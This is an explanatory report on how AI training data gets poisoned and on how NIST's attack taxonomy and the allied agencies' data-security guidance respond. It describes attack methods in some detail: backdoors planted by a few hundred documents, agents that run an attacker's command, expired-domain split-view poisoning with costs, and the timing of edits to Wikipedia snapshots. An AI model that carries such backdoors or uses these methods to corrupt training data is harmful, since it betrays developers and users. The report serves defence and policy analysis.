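# Government security guidance and requirements on training-data integrity

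## How training data is corrupted and what public agencies can do about it

An AI model learns its behaviour from its training data, which is the text, images, labels and feedback that developers give it, first in a long stage called pretraining and then in shorter stages of fine-tuning. Anyone who can change this data can, within limits, change the model's behaviour. In data poisoning, an attacker does this deliberately by inserting or altering training data. Public agencies in the United States, Britain, the European Union, China and elsewhere now treat poisoning as a security problem, and their measures range from glossaries to statutes. How much those measures can do depends on where the data comes from and at what point the attacker tampers with it.

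### Where the data comes from

Most pretraining text comes from web crawls, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves a copy of each. Common Crawl, the best-known public archive of these copies, supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training collection, and all of those in two others (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*). Companies that sell models publish much less about their mixtures, so the open collections are the best guide available. Developers also buy or license material that a crawler cannot reach, such as books and news archives, and pay contractors to write sample questions and answers for fine-tuning. Human feedback usually comes last. People mark the better of two answers from the model, and further training pushes the model towards answers like the ones they preferred.

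An attacker can corrupt data on the open web without breaking into any system. Anyone can publish a page, edit an online encyclopaedia, or buy an expired domain that a published dataset still links to. A contractor can add altered examples to a batch or reverse the labels that show which of two answers is better. Someone with access to a vendor's or developer's storage can change files long after they were last checked.

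Graf and colleagues estimated how often text that an attacker posts in web comment sections reaches a training set. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment software on 3.4% of them. To avoid touching live sites, they replaced real comments with adversarial ones in archived copies, then ran the copies through the tools that open projects use to prepare training data. About 72% of the planted comments survived the step that strips a page down to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages that held them then survived the filters for format, language and quality. Together, these rates give an attempt on a random page a 0.13% chance of reaching the training set. At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the set has to try roughly 190,000 pages, which automated posting can manage. The estimate counts attempts on pages with no comment section, so an attacker who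 skips those needs fewer attempts. But it also assumes that a crawler visits while the comment is still up.

### Why an intact file can still be poisoned

Many of the measures agencies recommend come from ordinary computer security, where the worry is that someone will tamper with a file after its owner has approved it. Integrity means that data has not changed without authorisation since a known point, but the data may already have been corrupted by then.

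The usual tool for checking a file's integrity is a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if the file changes. An engineer who records the hash today and computes it again next year can tell whether the file is the same. A digital signature is a cryptographic mark that shows who vouched for a file and that the file has not changed since. Provenance is the record of where data came from, when somebody obtained it and what they did to it.

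Hashes, signatures and provenance logs don't detect poison that was in the data before they were created. Suppose a stranger posts a poisoned comment under a newspaper article, and a crawler then saves the page. The developer hashes and signs the saved file and logs its source and date. These records are accurate and every later check against them will pass, but the model will still train on the comment, because the hash only shows that the file hasn't changed since the developer hashed it.

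Such records are still useful. A hash can reveal that an employee has altered a stored file, and a provenance log lets a developer who learns that a source was bad find everything that came from it and retrain without it. But discovering a bad source is hard when the poisoned data has created a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd string of characters. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally and passes its tests.

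### How much poison an attacker needs

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a share of the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the closing report of a US intelligence-research programme on backdoors, describes an earlier pretraining experiment in which poisoning 0.1% of the data was enough for three out of four attacks to persist through later fine-tuning. This measure is reassuring to developers of large models because it implies that an attacker must poison more documents as the training set grows. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

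In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models), the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI) reported that the success of simple backdoors depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). The team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is a rough gauge of a model's size. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the amount earlier research had found most efficient, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in each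 training set. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then several hundred random tokens. The team wanted a model that would produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. To test for this, they had each model continue passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is) of the continuations. They counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 for every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

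Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data and 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's. If the effect had depended on that share, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to affect the largest model as much as 250 affected the smallest.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger phrase. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples also gave a backdoor that switched the answers of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo into German a success rate above 80% at every dataset size tested.

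Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a narrow set of behaviours, and they leave open whether a more complicated one would need more poison. They also acknowledge that they did not show that the backdoors survive the realistic later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In their own small test, 2,000 corrective examples almost eliminated a language-switching backdoor in a 6.9-billion-parameter model. That test probably overstated how well the defence works, since the examples (German questions with English answers) directly countered the planted behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that producing gibberish is far from stealing data and that the largest model Souly and colleagues tested was much smaller than today's leading ones. Summaries of their study tend to omit these limits. ExecutiveGov's *Securing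 Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, written for military contractors, says that 250 documents work on a model "of any size", whereas the experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters.

### What later experiments changed

The number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the training data, still seems to determine whether a backdoor takes hold when the behaviour is harder to learn, though more examples are needed. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant hidden calls to outside software tools in a 4-billion-parameter model. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whatever the amount of clean data, and success became common only from about 1,000. That is at least ten times as many as GPT-3.5 Turbo needed to learn to switch into German.

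Clean data can dilute poisoned data if the poison is scarce. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which fine-tuning gave models a backdoor that made them answer one named person in German. With 500 poisoned examples, the poison lost its effect once enough clean data was added that a batch (the group of examples a model processes in one step) held fewer than one poisoned example on average. With 1,500, the backdoor persisted through up to 400,000 clean examples. More clean data therefore helps a developer near the threshold, but an attacker can cancel the gain by adding a thousand poisoned examples.

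The second point, survival through later training, matters more for policy, because a backdoor that ordinary fine-tuning removes poses little threat to the public. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built agents that carry out commands on a user's computer. They poisoned only the pretraining text, which totaled 100 billion tokens, and kept every later training stage clean. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, about half a million documents, the largest agent (4 billion parameters) issued the attacker's command on 92.7% of test requests when the trigger was a string that occurs naturally in the user's work. The rate was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker has to plant. Both rates count a request if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on benchmarks, and the poison read like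 ordinary technical prose, which makes it hard to filter out.

With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number in the 2025 study, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of requests in a single training run, versus 20% in the comparable run with the full amount of poison. A few hundred documents may therefore be enough to plant a crude behaviour in a raw model. But for a harmful action that has to survive later training on clean data, the amount of poison still mattered a great deal, at least at the model sizes Hu and colleagues trained.

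The evidence on whether larger models resist poisoning better is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that the attack succeeded on 13.1% of requests at 0.6 billion parameters and 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues trained models to favour one company over a rival, and after fine-tuning, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the planted bias while a 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%. The two studies planted different behaviours and used different later training, and their model sizes barely overlap. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean training on human preferences switched off a backdoor planted in an earlier stage of fine-tuning, while the TrojAI report cites backdoors that safety training failed to remove. Agencies that write rules on training data cannot count on later training to remove planted behaviour, or on a reliable test for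 backdoors in the finished model.

### What a government can do about it

The mildest measure a public agency can take is to publish a shared vocabulary, so that developers, auditors and ministries mean the same thing by terms such as "backdoor". The classification of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025 does this and imposes no obligations. Advice goes further and describes what a careful organisation would do. The main example is *AI Data Security*, which US, UK, Australian and New Zealand agencies published in May 2025.

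A control catalogue lists security advice as numbered safeguards, called controls, that an assessor can check one at a time. An overlay is a selection of these controls adapted to one kind of system. A catalogue is not binding by itself, but the government, as a large customer, often gives it force by requiring certain controls as a condition of purchase. This condition affects only companies that want the contract. A statute binds everyone it names, whether or not they sell to the government, and can carry fines, though legislators often write in general terms and leave the detail to regulators or standards bodies.

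Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* reports that US agencies replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official names and publications in 2026, under an executive order of 29 September that keeps the existing legal definition. Some bodies and projects therefore have two names. For example, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to *Pentagon Renames AI Unit to Super Intelligence Office* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, which quotes the Pentagon's release.

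Whatever the instrument, the same five questions show how much weight it can bear:

- Who must act?
- What must they do?
- What record results?
- Who checks?
- What is the sanction for a breach?

A measure is specific if it settles the first three, and enforceable if somebody has the power to check compliance and penalise a breach. A guideline that asks "organisations" to "consider the quality of their data" is neither specific nor enforceable. A contract meets both tests if it requires the supplier to hash every dataset on arrival, keep a log, and show it to the contracting officer on request or lose the contract. But a specific and enforceable measure may still not stop the attacks that researchers have demonstrated. This contract would not stop the comment that the stranger posted on Monday, because the comment would already be in the dataset when the supplier hashed it. To stop that comment,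 a rule has to govern which sources the developer accepts and how the developer screens their data before it is hashed.

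## The NIST classification of poisoning attacks

NIST develops measurements and technical standards for the US Department of Commerce. In March 2025 it published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2 E2025), a classification of attacks on AI by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). The six authors came from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco, and the US and British government institutes that test advanced AI. The report is meant to give people who build models and people who defend computer systems the same words for the same attacks. It surveys the research, groups the attacks, gives the groups identifiers, and describes the known defences and their weaknesses.

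### How the classification works

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle when the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

NIST divides AI systems into predictive and generative. Predictive AI assigns a category or number to each input, as a spam filter does, while generative AI produces text, images or other content. NIST also divides attacks by whether they happen in training or deployment, and poisoning happens in training. An edit to a web page is poisoning if a crawler copies the page into a training set. If a finished model instead reads the page while answering a user and follows instructions hidden in it, the attack is indirect prompt injection, which has its own defences.

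An attacker can have one of three goals against any system. An availability breakdown denies other users timely and reliable service, an integrity violation makes the system misperform in the way the attacker wants, and a privacy compromise exposes restricted information, such as the training data. Attacks on generative AI can have a fourth goal, misuse enablement, which means bypassing the owner's limits on what the model will produce. "Integrity" here describes the model's behaviour, not the state of a file as in ordinary computer security.

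Capabilities are what the attacker can control. For poisoning, the main one is control over part of the training data, and it matters whether the attacker also controls the labels. Others include control over the model's parameters or its source code. The attacker's knowledge ranges from everything about the system in white-box attacks to little or nothing in black-box attacks, with gray-box attacks in between.

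Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs at deployment, because someone has to supply the trigger. This is no longer true of all backdoor attacks. Hu and colleagues used naturally occurring triggers, which let an attacker poison the data and wait for a trigger to appear in the inputs.

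Each attack class has an identifier that begins with NISTAML. The next two digits usually stand for a goal, and a third digit marks the class. The poisoning entries are as follows.

| Identifier | Class | Index heading, predictive AI | Index heading, generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NISTAML.011 | Model poisoning | Availability | None |
| NISTAML.012 | Clean-label poisoning | Availability, integrity | None |
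| NISTAML.013 | Data poisoning | Availability | Availability, integrity |
| NISTAML.021 | Clean-label backdoor | Integrity | None |
| NISTAML.023 | Backdoor poisoning | Integrity | Integrity, privacy |
| NISTAML.024 | Targeted poisoning | Integrity | Integrity |
| NISTAML.026 | Model poisoning | Integrity | None |
| NISTAML.051 | Model poisoning | Supply chain | Supply chain |

The number .013 is ambiguous. In the index it means data poisoning in general, but in the chapter on predictive AI it heads the section on availability poisoning alone. A reader who sees only the number cannot tell whether the attacker wanted to make the model unusable or to control its behavior. The gibberish backdoor in the 250-document study is also hard to classify, because it uses a backdoor to cause a loss of service and the index has no backdoor class under availability.

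### The classes, their defences and the limits NIST admits

**Availability poisoning (.013)** degrades a model's performance for all users. In an early attack on spam filters, researchers wrote spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a filter trained on it began to block legitimate mail. An attacker can also flip the labels on training examples, though this may require changing a large share of the data. Because the damage is broad, ordinary measures such as accuracy usually reveal it, but only after the developer has paid for the training.

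Vassilev and colleagues therefore list two kinds of defence that work earlier. Sanitisation removes suspicious examples before training. One method drops any example that lowers the model's accuracy when added, which is much more practical for a spam filter than for a corpus of a hundred million documents. Others look for outliers or unusual clusters. Robust training changes the learning procedure, for example by training several models and taking a majority vote of their outputs, or by leaving out the examples that the model fits worst.

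They also recommend provenance and integrity attestation, or verifiable evidence of both, once the developer has sanitised the data.

**Clean-label poisoning (.012)** covers attackers who can supply examples but cannot choose the labels. Malware classifiers face this threat because anyone can upload files to a shared threat-intelligence service, where antivirus software assigns the labels. The taxonomy has no separate defences for this class, so defenders have to use sanitisation and robust training here too. However, in experiments on malware classifiers cited in the taxonomy, some sanitisation methods failed against clean-label backdoors.

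**Targeted poisoning (.024)** changes the model's output on a few inputs the attacker has chosen. Overall accuracy hardly changes, so the measures that expose availability poisoning are little help. An attacker who controls the labels can do it by inserting several copies of the target with the wrong label. To reduce the risk, Vassilev and colleagues suggest access controls on the training data, sanitisation, and provenance and integrity attestation. They also mention differential privacy, which limits any single record's influence on the model during training but may make the model less accurate. They call this class "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cite a proof that no defence can fully stop a variant that targets a whole subgroup of inputs.

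**Backdoor poisoning** (.023, or .021 for the clean-label version, in which the attacker cannot change labels) has the longest list of defences. In the first demonstration, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch in the attacker's chosen category. The clean-label version usually needs more poisoned examples.

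Sanitisation works better against backdoors when a relatively large share of the data is poisoned, so attackers who poison only a small share are harder to stop. In trigger reconstruction, the defender uses the trained model to search for a pattern that reliably makes it misclassify inputs, assuming the trigger sits in a fixed place. Model inspection looks for signs of a backdoor inside the model, and one such method requires the defender to train thousands of comparison models first. A developer who finds a backdoor can try to remove it by pruning parts of the model, retraining it or fine-tuning it.

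Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee. In one design, the developer splits the training data into separate subsets, trains a model on each, and combines their outputs by vote, so a poisoned document can corrupt only one vote. This works well against a handful of poisoned documents, but 250 of them could corrupt 250 votes. The developer would then need more than 500 models to be sure that the clean ones won, even if the clean models all agreed. Each model would train on less than 0.2% of the data, a loss that no developer of a large language model could accept. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that applying such defences to very large models is an unsolved problem.

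NIST notes that most backdoor defences were built for image classifiers and fixed triggers. It also cites a result that, without assumptions about the attack, nobody can tell a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. If a defence fails and the backdoor is discovered in use, a technique called poison forensics can trace it to the training examples responsible.

In **supply-chain model poisoning (.051)**, the victim receives a model that is already poisoned. A company that downloads a model somebody else trained never sees the training data, so rules about its own data handling will not help. NIST cites backdoors that survived both fine-tuning and safety training, as well as theoretical work on backdoors that no test could find. In *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a set of slides for a forum that spring, Vassilev (2025) calls it meaningless to scan a model's weights (its learned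 parameters), because nobody can tell from the numbers alone how the model will behave. He still advises scanning downloaded models before use, because some file formats can run hidden code when opened and a scanner can look for that.

To counter the behaviour itself, Vassilev and colleagues suggest research into methods such as looking inside the model for features that correspond to a backdoor, or detecting triggers as they arrive in inputs. In practice, they recommend treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the application to limit the damage from a bad output. The other two model-poisoning classes (.011 and .026) mostly concern federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model and a malicious participant can send corrupted updates.

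### Two attacks, step by step

Suppose an attacker buys an expired domain that a published dataset still links to. Many large datasets are only lists of links to files on other people's servers, so the domain's new owner controls what later downloaders get from those links. If a developer uses the data to train a language model, then under the NIST classification the system is generative, the stage is training, and the attacker's capability is training data control. If the attacker knows nothing about the model, the attack is black-box, or gray-box if the public list of links counts as knowledge of the training data.

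The identifier then depends on the attacker's goal. Pages that plant a trigger are backdoor poisoning (.023), pages that change what the model answers about one company are targeted poisoning (.024), and pages of junk that make the model worse in general come under .013. The identifiers differ for an image classifier trained on a list that pairs each link with a label, because the new owner controls the picture but not the label. That attack is clean-label (.012, or .021 if the picture carries a trigger).

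Vassilev and colleagues discuss bought domains in their section on supply-chain attacks, but the only numbered class in that section is model poisoning. To record both the route and the effect of an attack, someone writing an incident report would have to combine the general supply-chain number, .05, with one of the other numbers.

For web-scale data, NIST names one basic check that suits this attack well. The dataset provider publishes a cryptographic hash of every file, and the downloader recomputes the hashes. If a domain changed hands after the provider computed the hash, the new content will not match. Vassilev's slides also list certificates where possible, which would let the downloader confirm who published the hashes.

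The hash check has two gaps. An honest correction to a page also changes its hash, so the downloader has to either discard every changed file, including harmless ones, or examine them all. The check also needs a provider who hashed the page while it was clean, and a developer that runs its own crawler has none. Without such a provider, filtering is the only defence left, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that finding poison in a large corpus "may be very difficult". Filters look for data that differs from the rest. According to the slides, this becomes impossible when the poisoned and clean data overlap, which makes natural-sounding poison like that of Hu and colleagues hard to catch.

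The second attacker is a paid rater who corrupts human feedback. The system is again generative, and the attack occurs near the end of the training stage. The rater's capability is training data control, specifically control of the labels. This is probably a gray-box attack, since the rater sees the model's answers and can guess how the developer will use the ratings, but does not see the model's parameters.

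Vassilev and colleagues cite a demonstration in which poisoned feedback made a secret word work as a universal jailbreak, removing a model's restrictions for any request. The attack's method is backdoor poisoning (.023) and its goal is misuse enablement (.04), but the index lists only prompt injection under misuse enablement. This is inconsistent with their diagram of attacks on generative AI, which connects backdoor poisoning with misuse.

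Hashes can't detect a malicious rater's corrupted ratings, because the ratings are already corrupted when they are first recorded. The taxonomy's defences for poisoned generative models include no check on raters. A developer could adapt sanitisation by giving the same pairs of answers to several people and looking for raters who often disagree with the others. This might not catch a careful attacker who rated honestly except where the secret word appeared.

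### Is poisoning hard to carry out?

In their chapter on predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues write that poisoning attacks are "difficult to mount in the real world" because they require control over the training process, but they describe three that happened. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter. Somebody also submitted slightly altered samples of one family of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, so that the service would misclassify the family. All three systems kept learning from new input after their release, which allowed attackers to poison them through that input.

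Elsewhere, however, the same document warns that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets used for training, and that attacks on generative models may be practical because they need only a small portion of the data. Vassilev's slides put that portion at about 0.001% and state that large-scale poisoning is feasible.

Later experiments support the slides on this point. In the 250-document study, the poisoned share of the largest model's training data was about a sixth of the share that Vassilev gave. The comment-section attackers in Graf and colleagues' estimate also have no control over the training process. NIST's reason for calling poisoning difficult therefore no longer holds for models that learn from the open web.

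Poisoning could still be difficult for other reasons. Hu and colleagues needed far more poison to plant a harmful action, and both they and Graf's team worked on models they had trained themselves, not a commercial system. Getting text into a training set now looks easy, but it remains unproven that an attacker can make a large commercial model do something useful to them this way. NIST's remark is best read as applying to this second step.

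### Editions and revisions

NIST opened the first public draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) for comment in March 2023. The first finished edition, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024), came out in January 2024, although its publication number ends in E2023. It had neither the index of identifiers nor a section on real-world poisoning. Its short chapter on the AI supply chain had one section for all poisoning, which the 2025 edition splits into data poisoning and model poisoning. The 2025 edition also replaces the term "abuse" with "misuse".

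Some definitions also changed. The 2024 edition defined an availability attack as an indiscriminate attempt to break down a model's performance, and an integrity attack as one that led to incorrect predictions. The 2025 edition defines availability attacks in terms of other users' access to the service, and integrity attacks in terms of outputs that match the attacker's objective. A poisoned model that gives random wrong answers would have met the older definition of an integrity attack, but it is a doubtful case under the newer one. Contracts that use these terms should specify the edition.

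When NIST released the 2025 edition, it said it planned to update the report every year, and Vassilev's slides already had a line for the next edition. According to NIST's web page for the report, no new edition had appeared by mid-November 2026. The page records only a corrected file in April 2025, with updated author affiliations, and a June 2025 note about an error on the first page of the index, which NIST intends to fix in a future revision. The current text therefore predates the 250-document study and the experiments that followed it, so any estimate it gives of how much poison an attacker needs reflects the evidence available in early 2025.

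### Legal status and practical use

Vassilev and colleagues state that their guidance is voluntary, does not have the force of law, and replaces no existing regulation. It also creates no legal defence, so a developer who adopts every measure in it cannot rely on the document for protection if sued. They give no advice on risk tolerance because they say the acceptable level of risk depends too much on the application. A developer who finds 50 suspicious documents in a corpus can use the report to identify what kind of attack they might belong to, but not to decide whether it is acceptable to go ahead with training.

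Nearly all of the NIST document is general. The hash check comes closest to being specific, because it has a dataset's provider publish hashes and the downloader verify the data against them, and the published hashes serve as a record. Neither party is required to do this, and nobody checks whether they do.

In his slides, Vassilev calls the taxonomy a "foundational standard" and expects its identifiers to make possible precise references to attacks and defences, products that check compliance, and university courses. The identifiers would matter most in binding documents. A government contract could require a supplier to describe its defences against NISTAML.023 and NISTAML.024 for each dataset, and the supplier and auditor would then use the same definitions. Agencies that record incidents by identifier could count attacks consistently if they first agreed on how to handle the overlaps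 in the index.

Official bodies outside the United States have taken some notice of the taxonomy. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), an entry in the policy registry of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists the March 2025 edition among initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. Such an entry shows that officials know about the taxonomy, but not that they have written its identifiers into their own rules. NIST builds on the taxonomy in its control overlays for AI systems.

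The taxonomy alone would give Vassilev's compliance products little to check, because it contains no thresholds or pass-or-fail tests. A product could confirm that a developer had written something about backdoors, and perhaps that the developer had verified its hashes, but not that the training data was clean.

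## The allied agencies' guidance on securing AI data

On 22 May 2025, two months after NIST published its taxonomy, security agencies in four countries issued *AI Data Security*, a 22-page joint sheet on protecting the data behind AI systems. The agencies were the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Australia and New Zealand.

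The agencies wrote the guidance mainly for organisations that use AI systems in their daily operations, and they name US defence contractors, owners of national security systems, federal civilian agencies, and operators of critical infrastructure. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA encouraged the same groups to review it. The Australian Signals Directorate's edition (2025) is labelled for large organisations, infrastructure and government. Such organisations will usually buy or download a model and adapt it with their own records. They have no say in which web pages a frontier developer puts into its pretraining data, though a good part of the guidance concerns that.

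The sheet builds on two earlier documents. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* in 2023, and the agencies cite it for their advice on tracking provenance and monitoring a running system's inputs and outputs. The NSA and its partners published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* in April 2024, and the 2025 sheet extends it to the data used for training and operation. The agencies also cite the NIST taxonomy, but they use the January 2024 edition, which lacks the attack identifiers NIST introduced in March 2025. Readers therefore have to match the sheet's advice to NIST's classes by hand.

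### The ten practices

The agencies begin with ten general practices for the owners of AI systems. Three of them concern integrity: recording provenance, hashing data, and signing revisions.

On provenance, the agencies advise organisations to take data only from authoritative sources "to the extent possible", and to log the path that the data follows through the system in a signed database that works as an append-only ledger. People can add entries to such a ledger but cannot change or remove old ones, so an engineer corrects a record by adding a new entry that describes the correction. A common way to build one is to include in each entry a hash of the previous entry, so rewriting an old entry breaks every link that follows. The agencies want the ledger to help trace malicious changes and to stop any one person from altering data unnoticed. They limit the append-only recommendation to "where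 feasible" because they accept that organisations sometimes need to delete old material.

The agencies recommend checksums and cryptographic hashes for data in storage or in transit. A simple checksum catches accidental changes, such as those from a disk error, but an attacker can often construct an altered file with the same checksum. A cryptographic hash also detects deliberate changes, provided the owner keeps it somewhere an intruder cannot reach. Otherwise, the intruder could change both a record and its stored hash, and the altered record would pass the check.

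Digital signatures protect against an intruder who replaces a dataset's hash, because the intruder cannot forge the owner's signature on it. The owner signs the original dataset, and anyone who revises it later signs the revision. The agencies recommend quantum-resistant signature standards and the use of certificate authorities, which confirm who owns each signing key. Their advice on signing covers every stage of training that changes a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and human feedback. If each rater signs their own ratings, a developer who later distrusts one rater can find everything that person submitted.

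The other seven practices are to:

- use trusted computing infrastructure
- classify data by sensitivity and restrict access to it
- encrypt it
- store it on certified devices
- use privacy-preserving techniques, such as masking personal details
- erase drives securely before reuse
- repeat risk assessments

Access restrictions also hinder an insider who wants to tamper with data. Encryption and secure deletion have little to do with poisoning.

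The sheet's most exact instructions, under the heading of secure storage, are specific enough for an engineer to follow. Each time a training run opens the database, the organisation should verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, the organisation should abort the run and audit the whole database for changes. It should also add each lasting change to an item, even cropping an image, as a new entry with the change documented, so that the database holds a record of what people changed.

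The agencies take their definition of data integrity from the US intelligence community. It is broader than the usual definition in computer security because it covers how far people can trust data based on its origin and history, as well as whether anyone has unexpectedly changed data that moves between systems. Hashes and signatures can detect such changes, but they can't establish whether the data's origin and history make it trustworthy.

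### One dataset, two bad records

Suppose a water utility buys 10,000 maintenance reports, each labelled "urgent" or "routine", to fine-tune a model that sorts new reports. When the file arrives, an engineer hashes each report together with its label, and also hashes the whole set. She signs the list of hashes and enters the supplier's name and the date in the ledger.

In June, an employee with access to the storage system changes the label on report 4,112 from "urgent" to "routine". Before the next fine-tuning run, software recomputes the hashes. The hash of the whole set no longer matches, and the individual hashes show which report changed. The ledger contains no signed revision for that report, so the team stops the run, restores the original label and starts an audit.

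Report 7,350 also has a false label, but a worker at the supplier added it before the sale. The engineer computed the hash from the altered report, so the hash matches every time. The ledger lists the correct supplier and date, and the engineer's signature is genuine, so the utility trains on the false label. One such label would probably do little harm, but the checks would also pass 1,000 of them.

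The third case, between the other two, is that the employee in June had authority to sign revisions. He could then have changed the label, signed the change and passed the automatic check. His name would then be in the ledger, but that helps only if someone reads it.

The ledger's level of detail also depends on what the supplier passes on. If the utility later learns that one of the supplier's workers altered labels, it can find all 10,000 of the supplier's reports, but it can't tell which ones that worker handled unless the supplier kept its own log and shared it.

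The agencies do address report 7,350. They say that before data enters the system, whoever uses or compiles it should verify "as much as possible" that it contains nothing malicious or inaccurate, keep suspicious material out of storage, and then sign what remains. Screening before signing is the right order, but protection against poison from outside depends entirely on the screening, and the passage does not explain how to do it.

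### Expired domains

For data collected from the web, the agencies rely mainly on *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich, Nvidia and Robust Intelligence. The paper examines how an attacker could ensure that corrupted data ends up in a training set, a step that earlier research had mostly assumed. It describes two attacks, and the agencies' guidance includes both under the same names.

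In split-view poisoning, an attacker buys an expired domain that a dataset still links to. The name refers to the difference between what the curator saw there when compiling the list of links and what a later downloader gets.

Carlini and colleagues measured this exposure in ten image datasets, most of which paired each image with a caption. They looked up every domain from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired domains were for sale and ranked them by images per dollar. They report that an attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. The paper's table, which adds three newer datasets, gives a range of 0.01% to 0.61%. For $60 a year, the attacker would have controlled at least 0.01% of any of these datasets, or about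 40,000 of the 408 million captioned images listed in LAION-400M.

To test whether so small a share matters, the team replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025%, in its own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result. The team picked images that already had suitable captions, from domains that would have cost $1,000 in total, and left the captions unchanged because a domain's owner controls only the image. The model put a chosen picture into the category the team wanted in 60% of attempts. A variant of the attack, meant to make a safety filter flag an innocent picture as obscene, worked more than 90% of the time.

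An experiment supports the sheet's figure of roughly $1,000 for effective poisoning. The agencies also write that effective techniques can cost as little as $60, citing COYO-700M, another list of captioned images. The $60 figure has weaker support, because it is the price of controlling 0.01% of the data, and the researchers did not run an attack on that budget.

New datasets are exposed too. COYO-700M was released on 30 August 2022, during the research, and on that day $1,000 was enough to buy lapsed domains hosting 0.1% of its images. The domains had lapsed during the nearly year-long collection. People were also still downloading the older datasets' lists. The researchers bought six domains per dataset, returned an error message to every request, and logged more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack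 and found none. The one suspicious domain in an older dataset belonged to a speculator who was serving advertisements.

To counter split-view poisoning, the agencies recommend that curators attach a hash to every item and that downloaders discard any item that fails the hash check. They also recommend that curators periodically revisit the addresses and remove or flag anything that has changed. NIST also names the hash check, which can lead downloaders to discard a great deal of harmless data. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions, a list of 3.3 million images, with a fresh download in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the others had probably only been resized or re-encoded. A downloader who followed the agencies' advice would have discarded 1.8 million images, and the sheet includes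 no warning about this. A looser perceptual hash tolerates small changes to an image, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes it.

Adoption has been mixed. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets began to publish hashes of their images, and the team added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool. Three datasets that appeared after the paper did not include hashes. Two older face datasets had always had them or had added them later, but nearly all the download scripts ignored them. The maintainers of one large collection at first published hashes of the web addresses and captions, which do not protect the images. For hashes to protect the images, a curator has to publish hashes of the images and a downloader has to check them. The sheet's main readers control only the checking.

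### Edits timed to a snapshot

Frontrunning poisoning works on sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, so a malicious edit made at a random moment is unlikely to end up in a training set. But AI developers usually download a snapshot of the site, which Wikipedia makes twice a month. An edit that is on the page when the snapshot process reaches it stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer removes it from the live page ten minutes later.

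An attacker therefore needs to know when the process will reach a given article. Carlini and colleagues found that several programs work through the articles in order of their identification numbers, at a similar speed each time, and that Wikipedia's operator publishes the start time. The estimate is

predicted time = start of this snapshot + (article's time in the last snapshot − start of the last snapshot).

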